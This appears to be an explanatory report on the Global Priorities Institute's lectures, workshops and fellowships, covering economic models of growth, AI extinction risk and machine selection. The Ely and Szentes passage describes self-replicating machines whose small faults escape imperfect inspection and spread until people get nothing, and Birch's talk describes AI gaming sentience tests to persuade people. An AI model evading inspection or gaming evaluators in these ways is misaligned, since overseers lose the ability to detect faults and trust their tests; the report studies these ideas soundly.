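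He then considered whether it is worse for a disaster to strike everyone at once. Suppose two people each have an even chance of an income of 10 or 40. They could share a fate, or one could get 10 and the other 40. Fleurbaey and his co-author Stéphane Zuber would first replace each unequal outcome with an equal one that is just as good. With an inequality aversion of 1, incomes of 10 and 40 are as good as 20 each. Someone who doesn't mind risk would prefer the shared fate, which averages 25. To someone with a risk aversion of 2, the shared fate is worth only 16, so the unequal outcome is better. People who dislike risk more than inequality will therefore try hardest to avoid a common catastrophe, even if that means sacrificing a few.

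### Where will growth come from?

The case for discounting depends heavily on growth, and Jones (2021), in *The past and future of economic growth*, thought growth might slow sharply. Any number of people can use an idea such as the spreadsheet, whereas a computer makes only one worker more productive. Average income therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them. New ideas also get harder to find. By the time of Jones's study, doubling the density of computer chips every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

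Jones made a rough estimate of where US growth of 2% a year since the 1950s had come from.

| Source | Percentage points of growth per year |
|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | 0.3 |
| A larger share of people in research | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |

All but the last of these must eventually stop, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and not everyone can be a researcher. Long-run growth would then be about 0.3%, and the Ramsey formula with an inequality aversion of 2 and no pure time preference would give a discount rate of only 0.6%. If the population shrinks, living standards eventually stop rising.

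There is also reason for optimism, because the number of researchers could still grow. China and India are training more of them, and many talented women and poor people still lack the chance to become inventors. But in Jones's model, tripling the number of researchers would raise incomes by only about 40% in the long run.

AI could help by taking over research tasks. In a simple version of the model, knowledge grows at the rate of population growth divided by (β − α), where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and α is the automated share of research. Jones estimated β at about 3 for the whole economy. With 1% population growth, automating all research would raise the growth of knowledge only from 0.33% to 0.5%. If β were as low as the 0.2 he found for computer chips, automating a fifth of research would be enough to make growth explosive. Jones was cautious because a century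 of automation in research had not sped up growth.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Two years later, Jones (2023) asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a constant annual risk of extinction. AI is worth using as long as the growth rate divided by the risk is greater than the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the average American that value is about 6, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000.

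If the risk is 2% a year, the ratio is 5 and people should not use AI at all. If the risk is 1%, the ratio is 10, and they should use AI until rising incomes push the value of life up to 10. How long this takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, they should use AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. Jones acknowledged that he had made up the risk figures for illustration.

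His second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Benefit of AI if humanity survives | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95.1% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

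Infinite consumption justifies only slightly more risk than 10% growth because, with γ = 2, a year of life today has a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If incomes would otherwise stand still, infinite consumption would justify at most a one-in-seven risk of death. But ordinary growth would bring some of the same benefit anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7%.

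Longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose value as people get richer. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Caring more about the distant future usually lowers the acceptable risk, but longer lives can reverse this. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, less discounting lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves them. One reason is that the population is larger when people live longer and the birth rate stays the same. Much of this gain would disappear if the world could support only a limited number of people.

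The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones recognised that many people disagree, and Fleurbaey's method offers one way to give more weight to a catastrophe that everyone shares. Spending on safety is another omission. It is the subject of a later paper, which Jones (2025) listed in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* as "How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?"

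GPI listed Jones as a research affiliate. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, he thanked three other GPI affiliates and cited two of its working papers, and he presented the work in Oxford in June 2023, according to Oxford Talks. These links don't mean that his lecture led to the paper. He had already co-written a paper on AI and growth in 2019, and SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where he is a senior fellow, reports that he began the calculations out of curiosity.

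### AI and human agency

Acemoglu was the first Atkinson lecturer to make AI his main subject. In the lecture's abstract, he described human agency, people's ability to make decisions that shape their lives, as a fundamental value. He argued that it is threatened by society's growing emphasis on analytical skills and university education at the expense of other talents, and by the use of digital technology and AI to sideline people.

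He argued that these threats reinforce each other and have already widened the gaps in income, status and political voice between workers with and without degrees. He expected the next stage of AI to make this worse if developers concentrated on artificial general intelligence and excessive automation. But he thought AI could strengthen human agency if it were developed in a different direction.

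This concern applies even if people keep control of AI. A system that does exactly what its owner wants can still take decisions away from workers, so keeping AI under control might not help them. Automation produces some of the benefits in Jones's model, while Acemoglu considers too much of it part of the harm. Their concerns could overlap in the long run, since a permanent loss of human agency might count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

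Acemoglu held that agency is a fundamental value. Whether he is right is crucial, because higher incomes might compensate people for losing some agency if it matters only for making them happier, but might not if it matters in itself.

### Natural selection among people and machines

Two lecturers used ideas from evolution and reached very different conclusions. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2022*, Alger argued that natural selection favours people who care about others and who have a "Kantian" concern, which roughly means asking what would happen if everyone acted as they do. She rejected the idea that survival of the fittest makes people purely selfish.

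Her earlier work with Jörgen Weibull suggests how this could happen. Suppose two cooperative people who meet get 3 points each, and two selfish people get 1 each. When a selfish person meets a cooperative one, the selfish person gets 4 and the cooperative one gets nothing. If people meet at random, selfish people average more points. But suppose half of all meetings are sure to be between people of the same type, perhaps because they are related, and the rest are random. Then a selfish newcomer among cooperators averages 2.5 points, while the cooperators average about 3.

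Ely's lecture was about selection among machines. His abstract in Oxford Talks' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* (2025) matches that of a paper he wrote with Balazs Szentes. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. One present-day example they gave was the use of AI to train AI, so Ng's view that machines were far from improving themselves already looked dated. The model works as follows:

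1. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it. The machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it produces anything for people.
2. In the best arrangement, each machine makes exactly one copy to replace itself, and the rest of its output goes to consumers.
3. A copying error creates machines that make slightly more than one copy each. The copies inherit the error.
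4. If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can fall for the faulty machines. Firms then give them less electricity, and they don't spread.
5. If buyers have only a rough measure of how many copies a machine made, they can't reliably detect small errors. The faulty machines receive normal amounts of electricity and multiply.

Suppose the measurement can be wrong by up to 0.1 copies in either direction, with small mistakes more likely than large ones, and buyers discard everything they can identify as faulty. If the likelihood of a mistake falls in a straight line to zero at 0.1, the results are:

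| Extra copies per machine | Chance of detection | Growth of the faulty line per round |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.005% | +0.09% |

The market eliminates large errors but lets small ones spread. If measurement becomes more accurate, smaller errors still spread. Ely and Szentes proved that the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce nothing but more machines and people have nothing to consume. This happens even though firms can unplug any machine.

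The result depends on the assumption that the likelihood of a measurement error falls smoothly to zero at the maximum error size. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a 1% excess 5% of the time, and the faulty machines would die out as long as buyers discarded the ones they caught. The model also assumes that people can't rewrite the software and that there is no regulator.

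*The Selfish Machine*, a response to a similar argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, argues that people can select AI systems for docility and obedience, much as breeders domesticate animals. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers already try to select good machines but can't see small faults, so the success of domestication would depend partly on how well people can inspect the systems they select. The machines in the model have no feelings or intentions, so the danger does not require the conscious goals that Ng thought were many centuries away.

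## How did the workshops and fellowships work, and whom did they bring in?

GPI asked each memorial lecturer for a single talk, but it asked participants in its workshops and summer programmes to present or begin their own research on its questions. Several later published such research, and at least two workshop speakers joined GPI's staff. However, most of those whose work is easy to trace already cared about the long-term future or effective altruism, so GPI may have helped people who were already interested more often than it attracted new ones.

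### The workshops

The Global Priorities Institute's two-day Oxford Workshops included ordinary academic talks, but people could also take 10 or even 3 minutes to outline ideas they had barely begun to develop. The institute found the workshops very effective for informal discussion, because people could meet others with similar interests and start working together.

The second workshop, in July 2019, had 30 talks, mostly 30 to 40 minutes long, and a separate slot for speed talks, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *2nd Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. One speaker, the economics student Zach Groff, had found a mistake in a 1995 evolutionary model by Yew-Kwang Ng, the first Atkinson lecturer. The model implied more suffering than enjoyment in nature, and it had influenced many people who worry about wild animals. Groff reported that, once corrected, the model did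 not clearly show which was greater.

Most people attended by invitation, though GPI sometimes took applications. The Global Priorities Institute's *Oxford Workshops on Global Priorities Research* lists a genuine interest in the field and a good academic record among its selection criteria. GPI preferred senior researchers for the smaller workshops, because most people in the field were early in their careers.

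The pandemic forced GPI to cancel its March 2020 workshop and hold the next four online, each over three days. The online format made it cheaper and easier to take part. According to GPI's January 2022 update, the three workshops of 2020–21 drew 61 economists and 118 philosophers from outside GPI. Of these, 23 economists and 25 philosophers gave talks. Economists who attended were almost twice as likely to speak as philosophers (38% against 21%), which fits GPI's greater need for economists. GPI does not appear to have published attendance totals for later years.

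GPI counted 20 workshops, but its numbered series accounts for only 14. It had reached the 15th Oxford Workshop by December 2024, and the fourth was cancelled. A workshop on the economics of catastrophe in 2018–19 and one for students in June 2023 bring the total to 16. The other four may be the events that closed GPI's summer programmes in 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2023. This is a guess, since GPI gave no breakdown and might have counted other meetings.

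### From longtermism to AI

In its calls for the July 2019, June 2021 and December 2022 workshops, GPI put longtermism first and general questions about choosing between causes second. By 2021 it was explicitly inviting arguments both for and against longtermism. Joe Roussos, who spoke that June, asked how far anyone can trust their beliefs about a distant future full of possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. His abstract is in the Global Priorities Institute's *7th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*.

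Longtermists usually rely on Bayesian reasoning, in which people start with a probability for each possibility and revise it as they learn more. This leaves no room for learning about something entirely new. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, who both gave Parfit lectures, had proved that rational people cannot expect such discoveries to change their degrees of belief. Roussos thought longtermists should still be less confident than their calculations suggest, even though the proof seems to imply that they don't need to do anything about the problem now.

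AI was a minor topic at first. In July 2019, one of the 30 titles mentioned it. Olle Häggström spoke about challenges to the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Max Negele argued that the field should consider the possibility of machines that matter morally.

Three of the 15 talks in December 2022 were about AI, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *11th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*. Jonathan Birch discussed how to test whether an AI system is sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Researchers can look for markers of sentience in animals, such as tending a wound. But an AI system trained on human writing may imitate whatever behaviour persuades people that it has feelings. Birch called this the gaming problem and thought markers would work better for simpler systems, such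 as emulations of animal brains.

Vincent Conitzer argued that AI agents might cooperate better if their designers made them unlike people. Two copies of the same program, for instance, will make the same choice in the same situation, so neither can gain by betraying the other. Richard von Maydell modelled how AI might affect competition. The fixed cost of building AI infrastructure could keep less productive firms out of a market. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five days earlier, but GPI had presumably arranged these talks before then, so they were probably not a reaction to it.

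GPI still put longtermism first in its call for the *13th Oxford Workshop on Global Priorities Research*, in December 2023. Six months later, in the call for the 14th workshop, it no longer named longtermism but referred people to its research agenda, and it added psychology to the relevant disciplines.

Former GPI philosophers Andreas Mogensen and Hilary Greaves organised the 16th workshop for June 2026, according to PhilEvents. Their list of topics began with transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society on the scale of the industrial revolution, followed by how to weigh effects on different kinds of minds, and the long-term future. The organisers asked only for philosophical questions, whereas earlier calls had also included economics. Of the 23 speakers whose affiliations PhilEvents lists, 18 came from outside Oxford, including one from Eleos AI Research, which studies the possible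 welfare of AI systems.

### Four weeks in Oxford

Owen Clifton, a philosophy student at Queen's University in Canada, took part in the ECCP, the Global Priorities Institute's summer visitor programme, in 2022. Applicants had to submit a research proposal of up to one page, a CV, a short statement and the names of two referees. The institute wanted applicants to name a topic and explain why it was especially valuable for them to work on, but did not expect an original argument at this stage.

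Successful applicants spent four weeks in Oxford, from 6 June to 1 July. GPI covered their travel and accommodation. They worked with their supervisors, commented on each other's projects and were invited to a two-day workshop. A prize for the best paper usually followed the closing conference.

Clifton's project was about what people owe to future generations if morality involves more than producing the best results. He returned as a visitor in 2023, and Queen's University reported that only a couple of former fellows were invited back.

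The ECCP was smaller and less uniform in 2019, when 14 people visited for up to about eight weeks. GPI noted that the visitors' projects were often unconnected to their earlier work. The programme had 26 participants in 2021.

The Forethought Foundation advertised its own Global Priorities Fellowship on PhilJobs in November 2018. It offered graduate students £5,000 a year, productivity coaching, and a good chance of full funding for a doctorate. Applicants needed no experience of global priorities research, and the foundation encouraged newcomers. By 2022 the two organisations had a joint application process, and everyone on the ECCP automatically became a Forethought fellow unless they opted out. Postdocs received no stipend.

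The 2023 merger into the Oxford Global Priorities Fellowship therefore mostly completed a change that was already under way. The £5,000 stipend stayed, but participants now spent the four weeks planning a research project, which they presented at a closing workshop. They were supposed to do most of the research at home. They could meet their supervisor again during the following year and present the finished work at GPI's next June workshop, which had a prize for the best paper. This arrangement suited people who were trying a new subject, since four weeks is a short time to learn one and write a paper on it. It would also have shown GPI which fellows had kept working on their projects.

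Because of the gap in 2024, the 2023 fellows had no new cohort to meet when they were due to return. GPI then planned a programme for 15 June to 10 July 2025, but it probably did not run. There is no sign of a list of 2025 fellows or of a closing workshop, and GPI shut three weeks after the planned end date. As late as March 2025, GPI still expected applications to open "in autumn/winter 2025", months after the programme would have ended, though the year may have been a misprint for 2024.

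GPI also had a predoctoral programme in economics. Predoctoral fellows typically assist with research for a year or two before starting a doctorate. GPI listed 14 placements in its closing statement, including two each at Chicago and the London School of Economics and one each at Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, for example, went from GPI to a doctorate at Georgetown and became a Forethought fellow in 2022. The placements suggest that GPI chose or trained its fellows well, but they don't show how many still work on GPI's research questions.

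### What participants did next

The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* has short biographies of 14 fellows from 2019, nine of which mention effective altruism, the long-term future or global catastrophic risks. Philip Trammell, for example, was already working with GPI, and Signe Savén was on the board of Effective Altruism Sweden. The foundation posted these biographies after choosing the fellows, so some interests may have developed during the application process. The ECCP attracted similar people, such as Fırat Akova, who used his visit to study the political representation of future generations and whose doctoral thesis was on effective altruism, according to PhilPeople's *Fırat Akova*.

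The table follows five fellows to their later work.

| Fellow | Interests in the cohort list | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Trammell (2019) | Charitable trusts that grow for centuries | Papers on economic growth, existential risk and transformative AI |
| Hayden Wilkinson (2019) | Whether longtermism makes sense in an infinite universe | GPI postdoc from 2021; papers on fanaticism and infinite ethics |
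| Danny Bressler (2019) | Environmental economics and catastrophic risks | Prize-winning paper on deaths caused by carbon emissions |
| David Rhys Bernard (2022) | Long-term forecasting and measuring cause and effect | Working paper with two GPI researchers on estimating long-term effects |
| Karri Heikkinen (2022) | Longtermism and population ethics | Prize-winning paper on an objection to strong longtermism |

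Trammell is the clearest case of a move towards AI. He and Anton Korinek wrote *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which the *Annual Review of Economics* accepted. But he moved from one of GPI's topics to another, so GPI did not bring him in from a different field.

Bressler had also begun his work by the July 2019 workshop, two months before the first stipends were due. He presented an extension of William Nordhaus's climate model that counted deaths from warming. Counting them tripled the estimated harm from climate change to human welfare. In 2022 he and Heikkinen won the graduate awards, worth £2,000 each, in the Global Priorities Institute's *Prizes in Global Priorities Research* (2022).

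In July 2019 Bernard asked how a government could estimate the effect of giving money to poor children on their incomes as adults without waiting 20 years. He proposed using an intermediate result, such as test scores at age 11. If the money raises scores by 5 points, and older data link each point to an extra £200 a year in adult income, the estimated effect is £1,000 a year. The method works only if the money affects adult income entirely through test scores. If it also improves health, for instance, the estimate may be too low. Bernard became a fellow in 2022, and his paper with GPI's researchers appeared in 2023.

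The 2022 cohort was larger and more varied. The Forethought Foundation's *Global Priorities Fellows* lists 37 people for that year, including a philosopher of psychiatry, a clinical trials researcher and an economist who studied market design. If people like these had moved into global priorities research, that would be good evidence that the fellowship recruited people to the field. None of the three has a paper on GPI's final publication list, although the list omits most work by people outside the institute. Two other fellows, Jen Semler and Nicholas Emery-Xu, were already studying AI when they joined. Semler's doctorate was on whether artificial systems can be moral agents, and Emery-Xu worked on machine learning, economic growth and the risks of technological competition.

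### How much did GPI change?

GPI had some evidence of its influence. Outside authors contributed eight papers to its working paper series in 2020–21, and GPI believed several resulted fairly directly from contact with its staff. Five of that year's eight senior visitors were collaborating with GPI's researchers or working independently on very similar projects. The events also helped GPI hire. David Thorstad and Hayden Wilkinson spoke at the July 2019 workshop, and Thorstad became a postdoc at GPI in autumn 2020 and Wilkinson in August 2021.

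GPI said in its January 2022 update that it had no agreed quantitative measures of progress towards goals such as encouraging others to work on its topics. It used what it called "crude indicators", such as the number of papers published. It started designing better measures in 2021 but paused the work when its research manager resigned.

Even with better measures, GPI would have needed a comparison group, because it chose people partly for their interest in the field and many of them might have written similar papers anyway. For example, if 10 of the 26 ECCP participants in 2021 later published on GPI's topics, and so did 10 of the 26 best applicants it turned away, the programme would probably have made little difference to how many people entered the field. Comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out would be a fairer test, but GPI does not seem to have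 published such a comparison.

Wilkinson gave a talk at the December 2022 workshop on measuring the impact of philosophical research, which he thought funders almost always did poorly. He tentatively suggested that philosophers who want to improve the world should choose projects by the expected moral value of the information they produce. By this test, a paper that could redirect a large budget to a better cause is worth more than several that nobody will act on. He concluded that much global priorities research does well but is not clearly better than every alternative.

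### Who was missing, and who was paying?

In its January 2022 update, GPI described its staff, its academic fields and the effective altruism movement as heavily white and male. It feared that this would discourage other people from joining and make the imbalance worse. It set targets for the share of women at its workshops and in its visitor programmes, and met most of them. The targets were slightly above women's share in the fields GPI drew on, so women could still be a minority.

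In June 2023 the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) held the *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)*, a four-day event for students from under-represented groups, including women, people of colour and people from the Global South. The students attended the 12th Oxford Workshop and received individual advice on their research and careers, with all travel and accommodation paid for. Vivalt, the incoming director, also promised more mentoring and further work on diversity. GPI doesn't appear to have reported whether the mix of people at its events changed.

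Another concern is that donors may have shaped what participants chose to study. Open Philanthropy, GPI's main funder, also gave the Forethought Foundation £278,488 as part of its work on global catastrophic risks. In its first call for fellows, the foundation gave five examples of philosophical questions, all about the long-run future. It said its interests were wider, but a student who needed £5,000 still had an obvious reason to propose something similar.

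GPI does not seem to have responded to this concern directly, though its rules allowed some work on other subjects. ECCP participants could choose projects outside GPI's research agenda that fitted its mission. GPI also accepted prize entries on other questions that entrants considered crucial for the field.

GPI's researchers did not have to agree with longtermism either. In a talk at the June 2021 workshop, Thorstad accepted that longtermism is plausible for donors who can support any cause. But he argued that it often fails when people must choose within one cause, because the options with the greatest long-run benefits may not be available to them. He thought it also often fails when people have not thought of all their options.

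His later paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value. For example, if the risk of extinction is 1% in every century, humanity can expect to survive another 99 centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to 100. If the risk is 20%, the figure rises from 4 to 5. The gain is one century in both cases because a higher risk also leaves less of a future to save. Reducing risk could still be worth far more if the reduction lasted for many centuries.

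Thorstad also questioned arguments about AI risk. His *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) argues against the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses human intelligence. His *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) criticises the use of mathematical results to argue that AI systems would tend to seek power. Another critic within GPI was Gustav Alexandrie, who was a predoctoral fellow there according to PhilPeople's *Gustav Alexandrie*. He and the economist Maya Eden wrote a chapter on whether reducing extinction risk is uniquely cost-effective, and found that in standard population models it is not.

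This is good evidence that GPI's staff could reach conclusions its donors might not like. It is weaker evidence that money didn't influence their choice of subject, since Thorstad and Alexandrie were still writing about extinction, AI and the long-term future.
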